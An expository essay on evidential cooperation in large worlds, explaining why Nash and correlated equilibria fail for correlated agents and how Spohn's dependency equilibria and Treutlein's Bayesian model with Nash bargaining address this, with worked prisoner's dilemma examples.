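# Dependency equilibria as the solution concept for evidential cooperation in large worlds

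## Evidential cooperation and why Nash equilibrium does not describe it

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory about how agents who can never affect one another might still cooperate, without communicating or having anyone enforce a bargain. Suppose the universe is very large and contains many agents who make decisions in much the same way but want different things. When one of them puts some effort into serving the others' values, she gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, and some of those agents will be serving her values. If they all reason this way, they can all end up better off than if each had pursued only their own goals.

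Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, introduced evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) under the name multiverse-wide superrationality. His "multiverse" includes any universe large enough to hold many agents who cannot causally affect each other, even a single infinite space. The field has remained small. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that did some of the early work, no longer counts ECL among its priorities, though its *Overview* lists new papers up to 2025. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives the most detailed formal treatment and models ECL as a game. Treutlein had to abandon Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard account of what rational players will do, and a game with two players and two actions is enough to show why.

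### What the idea assumes

Agents have reason to cooperate only if they can gain from it. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it remains. She can keep reducing it, which adds 1 to her own utility, or she can help build a society of happy people who make art and do science, which adds 100 to the utility of agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and lives in a world already full of it, where a good deal of suffering would be easy to relieve. Each has reached diminishing returns on her own goal and cares about what happens in the other's world, so both gain if both help. But each would gain even more by receiving help without giving any, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

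The reason for cooperating anyway comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he described inviting twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each friend chose once between C (cooperate) and D (defect), and that choice counted against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Universal cooperation would therefore pay everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone settles the choice, every player will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Ideal reasoners will then either all play C or all play D, and they should play C because $57 is better than $19. He called players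 superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

His friends were not convinced. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the six decided by tossing a coin, and another cooperated because he did not want to appear in print as a defector. The result does not refute the argument about ideal reasoners, but it counts against assuming that clever people in the same situation will think alike.

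Oesterheld relies less on shared rationality and more on similarity. He begins with exact copies of one person, who must choose alike if they decide deterministically in identical circumstances. He then introduces small differences, such as one copy having lost a childhood memory or received the letter in a different font. The copies' choices are no longer certain to match but are still very likely to, and a match becomes gradually less likely as the differences accumulate. In a similar, earlier case, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a double in the other half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does, and spoke of "quasi-causing" the double's throw.

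Whether this gives a reason to act depends on one's decision theory. Someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the highest conditional expected utility, which is calculated using the probabilities of others' actions given that one takes that action. They therefore have a reason to cooperate if their cooperation is evidence that their twin will cooperate too. Causal decision theorists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out their reply for a prisoner's dilemma between twins: cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", because one twin's cooperation is good evidence of the other's but does not cause it, and each twin is better off defecting whatever the other does.

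The causal side has had more support among philosophers. Oesterheld cites a survey, published by Bourget and Chalmers in 2014, that included Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose after a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the choice. About 30% of the professional philosophers surveyed gave the causal answer and about 20% gave the evidential one. Functional decision theory and some unorthodox versions of causal decision theory also imply that twins should cooperate, but Treutlein builds his model on EDT. Someone certain of orthodox causal decision theory has no reason to take ECL into account, but Treutlein adds that people who give EDT any credence may have one.

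### The prisoner's dilemma with correlated players

In *Dependency Equilibria*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2007) wanted to show that cooperation can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma played once. He came to this game from the repeated version, not from thinking about distant civilisations. On the standard analysis, perfectly rational players who know the number of rounds in advance defect in every round, a conclusion he found "highly disconcerting". His two players are Ann and Bob. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

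| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns Ann 1 more than cooperating in either column, 3 instead of 2 or 1 instead of 0, so defection strictly dominates. Using dominance to justify defecting assumes that Bob's column does not depend on Ann's row. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general requirement that the states in an adequate decision matrix must be independent of the acts. Causal decision theorists take this to mean causal independence, which Ann and Bob have, but EDT requires probabilistic independence, which they lack because they are near-copies.

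Let q be the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann does, and r the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Ann's conditional expected utilities are then

- for cooperating: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q
- for defecting: 3r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 2r

Cooperation is at least as good when 2q ≥ 1 + 2r, which simplifies to q − r ≥ 1/2.

With these payoffs, defecting is worth 1 to Ann whatever Bob does, and Bob's cooperation is worth 2 to her whatever she does. The threshold therefore compares the sure 1 she gives up by cooperating with the rise of q − r in her probability of getting 2. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the levels of q and r can matter as well as the gap. With Hofstadter's payoffs, for example, the condition for two players is 3q ≥ 1 + 4r. If r is 1/2, cooperating is only as good for Ann as defecting, even if Bob is certain to cooperate when she does.

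A few made-up values show how Spohn's version behaves.

| How Ann sees Bob | q | r | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Near-identical | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Loosely similar | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Independent, probably kind | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Near-identical agents clear the threshold easily. Loosely similar agents do not, although Ann's choice is still some evidence of Bob's. People tend to get the last row wrong. There, Ann is confident that Bob will cooperate, but this gives her no reason to cooperate herself, because she would be just as confident if she defected. Whenever q equals r, defecting has an expected payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating.

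Correlation is also easy to lose when players get other evidence about one another. In another of Oesterheld's stories, twenty people play a game in which each can either give $2 to every other player or take $5 for herself. Before one of them submits her answer, a postal worker with a nearly perfect record of predicting these games tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice then adds almost nothing to what she knows about theirs, so q and r nearly coincide and EDT favours defecting. The other players hear similar forecasts and most of them defect too, which leaves them worse off than if they had heard nothing. This is part of why Oesterheld looks to the multiverse for this kind of cooperation. On Earth, people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, but they can't receive reports about agents beyond causal reach.

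In the same game, before she meets the postal worker, a player expects 38q dollars from cooperating and 5 + 38r from defecting, so cooperating is better if q exceeds r by only a little more than 5/38, or about 0.13. The more people there are whose cooperation would benefit her, the weaker the correlation with each of them can be. Oesterheld applies this to the universe at large: if one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators. That helps her only if the agents she correlates with include enough whose values differ from her own, which is open to doubt.

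### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing theirs while the others' stay fixed. The strategies may be mixed, meaning they assign probabilities to actions. These probabilities can describe a player randomizing, but as Spohn points out, they can equally well represent what other people believe about the player. The second interpretation suits ECL better.

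Let t be the probability that Bob cooperates in a candidate equilibrium. Ann's expected utility is 2t if she cooperates and 1 + 2t if she defects. The same t appears in both expressions because the definition holds Bob's strategy fixed while Ann's varies. In the earlier notation, q = r = t, so the gap between q and r is zero for every t, and Ann defects. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so joint defection, with a payoff of 1 each, is the only Nash equilibrium of the game.

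When players' choices are independent, this is the right answer, even according to EDT. Hofstadter says so about his own game, and Treutlein proves more generally that evidential reasoning then leads back to the ordinary Nash equilibria. But the definition of Nash equilibrium assumes independence. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob will match her but has no idea what either of them will do. She gives probability 1/2 to joint cooperation, 1/2 to joint defection and 0 to the mixed outcomes. No pair of independent strategies can produce these probabilities. For example, if each player independently cooperates half the time, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4.

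Game theorists have ways of sustaining cooperation, but these do not work between agents in causally disconnected parts of the universe, who never learn what the others did and so cannot punish them for it. One way is to repeat the game, so that players can punish defection later. On the standard analysis, even that fails if perfectly rational players know how many rounds there will be, which is the result that troubled Spohn. Another way is to let the players commit in advance, with an outside mechanism that penalizes anyone who breaks the commitment.

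### Correlated equilibrium

Game theory does have a standard solution concept that drops independence. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. The usual story has a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination, and then tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by deviating from the recommendation while the others still obey. Formally, for every action a that Ann might hear recommended and every alternative a′,

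Σ p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) u(a′, b),

where the sums run over Bob's actions b, u is Ann's utility, and p(b | a) is the probability that Bob's recommendation is b given that hers is a. The matching condition holds for Bob.

In some games this lets players do better than they could in any mixture of Nash equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing. Take the twins' belief from above and turn it into a mediator's coin toss: heads, both hear "cooperate"; tails, both hear "defect". When Ann hears "cooperate", she knows that Bob has heard it too. Obeying gets her 2, and defecting against an obedient Bob gets her 3, so she deviates and the scheme collapses. Other distributions fare no better. If x is the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann's recommendation is to cooperate, obeying yields 2x and deviating yields 1 + 2x, and the difference is again 1 for any x. (The inequality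 that Spohn prints is somewhat looser than the usual one, since it evaluates deviations by Bob's overall probabilities rather than by those conditional on Ann's recommendation. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint defection is the only distribution that passes either test.)

The calculation gets 3 by combining Ann's defection with the belief about Bob that she holds on the supposition that she cooperates. This is reasonable with a real mediator, because Bob has already received his instruction, and if only the recommendations connect the two players, Ann's disobedience is no evidence that Bob will disobey. ECL has no mediator, and Treutlein interprets the joint distribution as a belief the players share about what they will all do. The players are connected because they deliberate alike, so whatever would lead Ann to defect would probably lead Bob to defect too. If they are exact copies, the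 outcome in which she gets 3 has probability zero.

Removing the mediator would not fix this. Aumann himself was willing to read the probabilities as beliefs, and the inequality stays the same on that reading. The problem for ECL is what Spohn calls the "standard of comparison". The same p(b | a) appears on both sides of the inequality, so the players' beliefs about each other do not change when the action being evaluated changes.

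Oesterheld had seen that Nash equilibrium was the wrong target. He wrote that the best strategy for a follower of EDT is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. But he thought this rule could not be applied directly when players face different options, because it is then unclear which of their choices go together, so he asked what compromise they should aim for. That left open which shared beliefs would make each player's action the best one in that player's own judgment. A solution concept that answers this has to start from a joint distribution, as Aumann's does, and then evaluate cooperating by what Ann believes about Bob given that she cooperates, and defecting by what she believes about him given that she defects. Spohn's dependency equilibrium is based on that comparison.

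## Spohn's definition of dependency equilibrium

A dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution in which every action played with positive probability has the highest conditional expected utility for the player who takes it. As before, let p(b | a) be the probability that Bob plays b given that Ann plays a. Spohn first wrote the condition as follows. For every action a that Ann plays with positive probability, and every alternative a′,

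Σ p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) u(a′, b),

where the sums run over Bob's actions b. Bob's condition has the same form. Only one prime mark separates this inequality from the one for correlated equilibrium, but because of it the right-hand side now uses what Ann believes about Bob given that she plays a′.

Spohn himself pointed out a flaw in this version. The probability of b given a′ is the probability of both divided by the probability of a′, so it is undefined if Ann is certain not to play a′. For example, if Ann and Bob are both certain to cooperate, the probability of Bob's action given that Ann defects is undefined, so the expected utility of cooperating can't be compared with that of defecting.

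### The approximating sequence

Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, the longer paper that introduced the concept, considered three repairs. One is to use infinitesimal probabilities. Another is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that they can exist even for events of probability zero. Spohn preferred this but chose a third method, limits, because game theorists were used to it. In his official definition, a joint distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence of distributions p₁, p₂, p₃, … such that

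- each pₖ gives every combination of actions positive probability;
- pₖ converges to p as k grows;
- for every action a that has positive probability in p, and every alternative a′, the limit of Σ pₖ(b | a) u(a, b) is at least the limit of Σ pₖ(b | a′) u(a′, b), and likewise for Bob.

Treutlein relaxes the first requirement slightly. In his version each action needs positive probability, but each combination of actions does not.

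One suitable sequence is enough to make p an equilibrium, even if other sequences converge to p and violate the inequality. This makes the concept more permissive than it may look, because the sequence specifies what Ann believes about Bob on the supposition that she does something she is certain not to do, and p leaves this open. Calling p an equilibrium therefore means that some such beliefs would make each player's action optimal, but it doesn't imply that any actual players have those beliefs.

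In *Dependency Equilibria: Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, Spohn, Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus give an essentially equivalent definition that is easier to picture. The manuscript is undated, headed "Submitted to Theoretical Economics" and apparently unpublished. In their definition, the players share a ranked list of beliefs. To evaluate an action, a player uses the first belief on the list that gives the action positive probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the first belief might be that both players cooperate and the second that both defect.

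### The prisoner's dilemma

In Ann and Bob's game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 3. Let pₖ assign probability (k−1)/k to joint cooperation and 1/k to joint defection, as Treutlein does in one of his examples. As k grows, pₖ converges to certainty that both cooperate. Under each pₖ, Bob cooperates if Ann cooperates and defects if she defects, so Ann's conditional expected utility is 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. The same holds for Bob, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

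This sequence gives the one-sided outcomes probability zero, which Treutlein's version allows and Spohn's does not. To satisfy Spohn's definition, we can move a probability of 1/k² from joint cooperation to each one-sided outcome, starting at k = 3. Bob then cooperates with probability 1/(k+1) when Ann defects, so her expected payoff from defecting is 1 + 2/(k+1), which still tends to 1.

Independent deviations would not support cooperation. If each player defects with probability 1/k regardless of what the other does, the distributions still converge to both players cooperating with certainty. But Bob then cooperates with probability (k−1)/k whatever Ann does, so her expected payoff tends to 2 if she cooperates and 3 if she defects. Cooperation is an equilibrium because of the belief that if one player defected, the other would be defecting too.

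There are also equilibria in which the players are unsure what they will do. Spohn found a family of them with these probabilities, for any x from 0 to 1:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| **Ann defects** | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Adding up the rows shows that Ann cooperates with probability x, and so does Bob. Bob cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 given that Ann cooperates, and with probability x/2 given that she defects. Cooperating therefore gives her an expected payoff of 2 × (1 + x)/2 = 1 + x, and defecting gives her 1 + 2 × x/2, which is also 1 + x.

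At x = 1/2, joint cooperation and joint defection each have probability 3/8, and the two one-sided outcomes each have probability 1/8. Bob cooperates with probability 3/4 if Ann cooperates and 1/4 if she defects, so both of her actions give her an expected utility of 1.5. At x = 0, the dependency equilibrium is joint defection, which is the Nash equilibrium, and at x = 1 it is joint cooperation.

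In these mixed cases, both of Ann's actions have positive probability, so both must be best and therefore equally good. This means the gap between the two conditional probabilities is exactly 1/2, the threshold at which cooperating becomes as good as defecting. If the correlation were stronger, cooperating would be better, and the distribution would not be an equilibrium. For example, exact copies who think joint cooperation and joint defection equally likely give probability 1/2 to defecting, although neither has reason to defect. They can't keep these beliefs if they expect each other to follow EDT.

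Other equilibria favour one player. For instance, joint cooperation, joint defection, and the outcome in which Ann alone defects can each have probability 1/3. Ann then expects 2 from either of her actions, and Bob expects 1 from either of his. Bob cannot expect less than 1 in any dependency equilibrium, because defecting gets him at least 1 whatever Ann does. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove more generally that no player in a dependency equilibrium expects less than the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves with a single action.

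### Players who always miss each other

That guarantee can be very low. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, Ann and Bob each choose a concert and want to go to the same one. If both go to Bach, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing.

One of Spohn's dependency equilibria gives probability 2/3 to the outcome in which Ann goes to Bach and Bob to Stravinsky, and 1/3 to the reverse. Ann is sure that Bob will go to whichever concert she doesn't. Both choices therefore give her a payoff of zero, so neither is better, and the same is true for Bob. Any other split between the two outcomes would also be an equilibrium, since every payoff is zero. Even the worst Nash equilibrium, in which the players randomise independently, gives each of them an expected payoff of 2/3.

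The beliefs behind this equilibrium are not absurd if the players are similar. Ann prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky, so if they reason alike, they may both insist on their favourite or both give way, and in either case they go to different concerts. Correlation helps in the prisoner's dilemma because players who act alike there either both cooperate or both defect, but it can do harm in other games.

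Whether the definition uses an inequality or an equation also matters in this game. In *Dependency Equilibria: Boundary Cases and Their Real Algebraic Geometry*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) consider a stricter version in which all of a player's actions must have equal expected payoffs in the limit, including those she is certain not to take. This excludes the Nash equilibrium in which both go to Bach, because Ann gets 2 there and could never expect more than 1 from going to Stravinsky, whatever she believed about Bob. Under Spohn's inequality it remains an equilibrium, and *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) includes a proof that the same is true of every Nash equilibrium in games with two players and two actions each. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also satisfies the stricter version, because the mixed equilibria above approach it as x tends to 1 and both actions have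 the same expected payoff in each of them.

### Outcomes at least as good as a Nash equilibrium

Spohn's main general result, Observation 5, is that a combination of pure actions is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. To prove this for a combination (a, b), we give weight (k−1)/k to (a, b) for each k and spread the remaining 1/k over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities in that Nash equilibrium.

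1. If Ann plays a, she becomes certain as k grows that Bob plays b, so her payoff tends to u(a, b).
2. If she plays some other action a′, this can only come from the Nash part of the mixture, where Bob's action is independent of hers. She therefore expects him to play according to t, for every k.
3. Against t, no action earns her more than her Nash payoff, and by assumption u(a, b) is at least that much. So a is at least as good as a′.

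The same argument works for Bob. If the Nash equilibrium never uses a′, Spohn adds a small probability of a′ combined with t. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is joint defection, this construction gives the sequence already used for mutual cooperation.

A less familiar example is the game Hawk and Dove, in which two doves get 6 each, two hawks get nothing, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 7 while the dove gets 2. Two doves are not in a Nash equilibrium, since either would gain by switching to hawk. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player plays dove with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3, or about 4.67. Because 6 is more than that, the pair of doves is a dependency equilibrium. If Ann considers playing hawk, she expects Bob to play dove with probability only 2/3, so her expected payoff is 14/3 instead of 7. No correlated equilibrium of this game gives both players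 more than 5.25.

The proof doesn't require the players to have the same options or payoffs. This matters for ECL because agents in different parts of the universe will rarely face identical choices. Philosophers had already defended cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with a "mirror principle", the claim that people in the same situation act in the same way. Spohn accepted their conclusion but found the argument too quick, partly because it is hard to apply to asymmetric situations.

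Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus extend the result to any finite number of players and replace the Nash equilibrium with any dependency equilibrium. Any pure outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium is therefore also a dependency equilibrium. The proof can follow the same plan, with beliefs reverting to the original equilibrium after a deviation. They emphasise that individually rational players can therefore reach efficient outcomes. But the theorem also applies to bad outcomes. In Bach or Stravinsky, it is a dependency equilibrium for each player to go to their own favourite concert for certain, because both get zero, which is as good for them as the dependency equilibrium in which they always miss each other.

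A dependency equilibrium can be worse for one player than a game's only Nash equilibrium. In the manuscript's small ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide $4 either 3 to 1 in his favour or equally, and a responder accepts or rejects. The only Nash equilibrium is the unequal offer with acceptance. The equal split is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks the responder would probably reject the unequal offer. The example is somewhat artificial because the responder in this version chooses without seeing the offer.

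### The causal-loop objection

Spohn first thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them as nonsense. When the probability of an event varies with what a person does, the natural explanation is that the action influences the event. If Bob chooses after watching Ann, for example, his choice depends on hers. But in a dependency equilibrium Ann's choice also depends on Bob's, which seems to require a causal loop. And in the games Spohn considers, neither player's choice can influence the other's.

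He later answered the objection with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that two correlated events may have a common cause, in which case neither needs to influence the other. The 2003 paper works this out with causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. When a graph omits a variable, an arrow between two of the remaining variables may reflect a common cause that the graph no longer shows. The apparent loop between Ann's and Bob's actions could arise this way.

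According to Spohn, ordinary decision models describe a player's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to the action, but do not include it as a variable. His "reflexive" decision models do include it, and in them it can have effects besides the action. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's state of mind may cause both her choice and the prediction of it. In a model without that state, the choice itself appears to cause the prediction. Spohn gave up the orthodox causal answer to the problem, which he had long defended. He applied the same analysis to the prisoner's dilemma, where the two players' decision situations may be jointly caused and so "entangled". The players can maintain the entanglement and cooperate, or break it and defect.

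A causal decision theorist may reply that a choice should count as an intervention, cut off from whatever would otherwise have caused it, so that from the chooser's point of view no common cause remains. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus respond that choices do come from the players' states of mind, which may have had plenty of time to affect one another. The two criminals in the original story have committed crimes together for years, and they need not abandon their linked expectations when the police put them in separate cells. This explains how the players' choices can be correlated without a causal loop, but it does not settle whether the correlation should affect what they do, because causal decision theorists can accept the common cause and still recommend defecting.

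The example of the criminals also fits ECL badly, since agents beyond causal reach have no shared past of this kind. Treutlein notes that the dependence in ECL comes from similar decision procedures in similar situations, without earlier contact. He suggests that the dependence could be logical, which may not require a common cause, or that the similarity itself could count as an abstract common cause. Hofstadter's two schoolchildren are a simple example of such dependence.

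*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways such similarity can arise. Its "embedded equilibria", partly inspired by Spohn's concept, apply to artificial agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. These agents may be similar because they share an origin, as AI systems built from the same base model do, or because they independently arrived at similar solutions to similar tasks. Similarity between distant civilisations would have to come mostly from independent convergence. How strong the resulting correlation would be is an empirical question that the equilibrium concept does not settle.

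### How players might reach an equilibrium

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus also ask what would lead players to a dependency equilibrium. One of their results is that if all players have the same conditional and unconditional beliefs about what everyone will do, know this about one another, and know that everyone maximises conditional expected utility, then those beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. They call this theorem as trivial as its counterpart for Nash equilibrium. The demanding assumption is that players have the same beliefs. Treutlein makes a similar assumption, but considers it too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation aligns the players' beliefs.

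In their other approach, a player revises her beliefs step by step, moving probability towards the actions that currently look best. This process may never settle. If it does, it settles on a dependency equilibrium in her own beliefs, though two players may settle on different ones. Two of the three revision rules they study adjust each player's actions separately, which can gradually erode the correlation the player started with. The third preserves the correlation by shifting probability between whole combinations of actions. They compare this rule to keeping a record of how often each combination occurs in actual or imagined play, though agents who never observe one another could only use imagined play.

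### Three similar concepts

Treutlein mentions three related equilibrium concepts that he did not examine, and Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus compare each of them with their own. The closest is the evidential equilibrium of Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami, in which each player has a rule for predicting the others' actions from her own. It coincides with dependency equilibrium for two players, apart from a technicality about mixed strategies, but differs for three or more because each player predicts the others separately and treats them as independent of one another. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami regard this kind of reasoning as a mental shortcut that describes how people behave, while Spohn considers it rational. Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski study "magical thinking", a player's mistaken belief that her choice influences her opponent to choose the same action. They cover only symmetric two-player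 games, and a dependency equilibrium involves no such mistake. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass model "translucent" players, who believe that others may detect a change of strategy and respond to it. These players maximise ordinary expected utility, given their beliefs about what others would do in response to a change. People who meet in person might detect a change from facial expressions or body language, but agents in causally disconnected parts of the universe cannot observe such cues.

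## Treutlein's model and the gains from cooperation

Ann and Bob each know that the other exists and what the other wants. Agents in distant parts of the universe can only guess which other civilisations exist, what they value and what they could do for anyone else. Treutlein therefore extends dependency equilibrium to a Bayesian game, in which players are uncertain about one another. He then adds a bargaining problem, because many compromises would benefit everyone and the players need to settle on one.

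### Players and types

Each player in the model is a universe with a civilisation capable of ECL, where a "universe" may just be a far-off region of space. A player's type consists of the civilisation's values and its options for serving each type's values. Players know their own type and the number of players, n, but not the types of the others. They have a common prior, a probability distribution over the ways of assigning types to players, and each player updates it on her own type. This gives p(t′ | t), the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player having type t′.

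Treutlein also assumes additive separability, so a player's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. This holds for total utilitarians, who add up welfare wherever it occurs, but not for people who care about average welfare across all universes, because for them the value of one more happy life depends on how everyone else is doing. The assumption allows diminishing returns within each universe but not across all of them together. Under a further assumption, anonymity, players' types matter, but not which player has which type.

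Let α be a plan that gives each type t an action αₜ, and let uₜ′ₜ(a) be the utility that a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t by taking action a. The expected utility of a player of type t is then

EUₜ(α) = uₜₜ(αₜ) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) uₜ′ₜ(αₜ′),

where the sum runs over all types, including t itself. The first term is what she does for her own values in her own universe, and the rest is what she expects from the other n − 1 players. If there are a billion players, her own contribution is a negligible part of the total, so Treutlein drops it. This may seem odd, since her own universe is the only place she can affect. But under EDT her choice is also evidence about what everyone similar to her does, and when n is large, nearly all of its value comes from there. The approximation can fail if there are about as many types as players, because she then expects only a few players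 of any given type.

Suppose that by default each type serves only its own values, and call this plan β. When n is large, a compromise α leaves type t at least as well off as β if

Σ p(t′ | t) [uₜ′ₜ(αₜ′) − uₜ′ₜ(βₜ′)] ≥ p(t | t) [uₜₜ(βₜ) − uₜₜ(αₜ)],

where the sum now leaves out t. What the other types add, weighted by her belief in them, must be at least what her own type gives up, weighted by her belief in it. (The inequality in the summary of Treutlein's report has the sign of the left side reversed, but a corollary later in the report has it right.) The cost on the right is easy to overlook. When she cooperates, she learns that other players with her values are probably also diverting effort away from those values. If she is certain that everyone shares her type, nobody can compensate her for this, and no trade is possible.

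She may also doubt that the others reason as she does. Treutlein shows that the model can already represent a simple version of this doubt. He divides each type into cooperators, who are similar enough for ECL, and everyone else, whose actions are independent of the cooperators' actions. When n is large, even a small share of cooperators makes no difference if the share is the same in every type. If cooperators are rarer among the other types, the effect is the same as if she gave those types a lower probability. For example, suppose she thinks that half of the other players share her type, and that cooperators make up all of that half but only half of the rest. She should then act as if the probabilities were 2/3 for her own type and 1/3 for the rest.

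### A prisoner's dilemma between types

In the Bayesian version of dependency equilibrium, the shared belief s assigns probabilities to combinations of actions for every possible assignment of types. A player of type t evaluates action a by

uₜₜ(a) + (n − 1) Σ s(a′, t′ | a, t) uₜ′ₜ(a′),

where s(a′, t′ | a, t) is the probability that another player is of type t′ and plays a′, given that she is of type t and plays a. Otherwise the definition is Spohn's, with his condition applied to every type. Her action can change what she expects other players to do, but not which types she expects them to be.

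Treutlein illustrates the definition with a prisoner's dilemma between two types. A player who cooperates produces 2 for every player, while one who defects produces 3 for every player of her own type and nothing for the other type. Each player thinks any other player is equally likely to be of either type, and players of the same type always act alike.

Suppose there are m other players. Let q be the probability that the other type cooperates given that her type does, and r the probability that it cooperates given that her type defects. Her conditional expected utilities are

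- for cooperating: 2 + m + mq
- for defecting: 3 + 1.5m + mr

If the two types are sure to match each other, q is 1 and r is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 + 2m and defecting is worth 3 + 1.5m.

| Other players (m) | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 |

With only one other player, cooperation has no place in any equilibrium of this kind, even if the types match perfectly. Half the time the other player shares her type, and then both would have done better to defect. With two others the actions tie, which is enough to make universal cooperation an equilibrium, and with three or more others cooperating is strictly better. (Treutlein describes his larger example as having ten players, but his figures are the ones for ten others.)

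If the types do not match perfectly, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when q − r ≥ 1/2 + 1/m. This threshold falls as the number of players grows, but never below 1/2. The result is much less encouraging than in Oesterheld's game with $2 gifts, where the required gap keeps shrinking as the group grows. The games differ because a player's cooperation in Oesterheld's game cost only her own $5, while here every player who shares her values also gives something up when she does.

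That loss would be smaller if players of the same type were less closely correlated. Let g be the probability that another player of her own type cooperates given that she does, minus the probability that the other player cooperates given that she defects. The condition then becomes q − r ≥ g/2 + 1/m. With many players, even a weak correlation with the other type can be enough if it is at least half as strong as the correlation with her own type.

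### Which outcomes are equilibria

If players' actions are independent, a player's choice gives her no evidence about what the others do, so only the first term, uₜₜ(a), depends on her action. She therefore does whatever is best for her own values in her own universe. All players choosing this way is the game's only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, apart from ties between equally good actions. It is also the only dependency equilibrium if the players' actions are independent throughout the approximating sequence.

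Correlation allows far more. Treutlein generalises Spohn's Observation 5 to any number of players with uncertain types. In his theorem, α is a dependency equilibrium if there is a fallback plan β such that no action would give any type more than it gets under α when the other types follow β. As in Spohn's proof, each type expects the others to fall back on β if it departs from α. The fallback need not be an equilibrium, but if it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the condition is met whenever α is at least as good as β for every type. Every Pareto improvement on a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

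This makes cooperation consistent with evidential reasoning, but it hardly limits the form cooperation takes. If two types can each gain by serving the other's values, the equilibria include deals that split the gains evenly and deals that give almost all of them to one side. Treutlein concludes that dependency equilibria alone do little to narrow down what players should believe about one another.

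### Choosing a compromise

Oesterheld suggested that all cooperators maximise the same sum of utility functions, after rescaling the functions to have equal variance. Treutlein agrees that they need to maximise a common sum. Suppose that making one more unit of art means giving up one unit of suffering relief in one universe and three units in another. Making one more unit of art in the first universe and one less in the second would leave the total amount of art unchanged and gain two units of relief. Gains like this remain until everyone trades off the different values at the same rate. Treutlein proves this for cases where the options vary smoothly.

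He objects to the rescaling because it can leave a cooperator worse off than with no compromise. In his example, one player can give another 3 units of utility by giving up 1 of his own. The other player has nothing to offer in return, since what she does by default is already best for both of them. Their utility functions have the same variance, so the gift raises the rescaled sum. But it leaves the giver 1 unit worse off, so a rational player in his position would not take part.

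Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It starts from a disagreement point, the payoffs assumed if the parties reach no compromise, and selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over that point. In the Bayesian version, Treutlein follows the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in raising each type's gain to a power equal to the type's prior probability. With these weights, dividing a type into two identical ones does not change the result. He mostly uses the Bayesian Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, though he later questions this choice.

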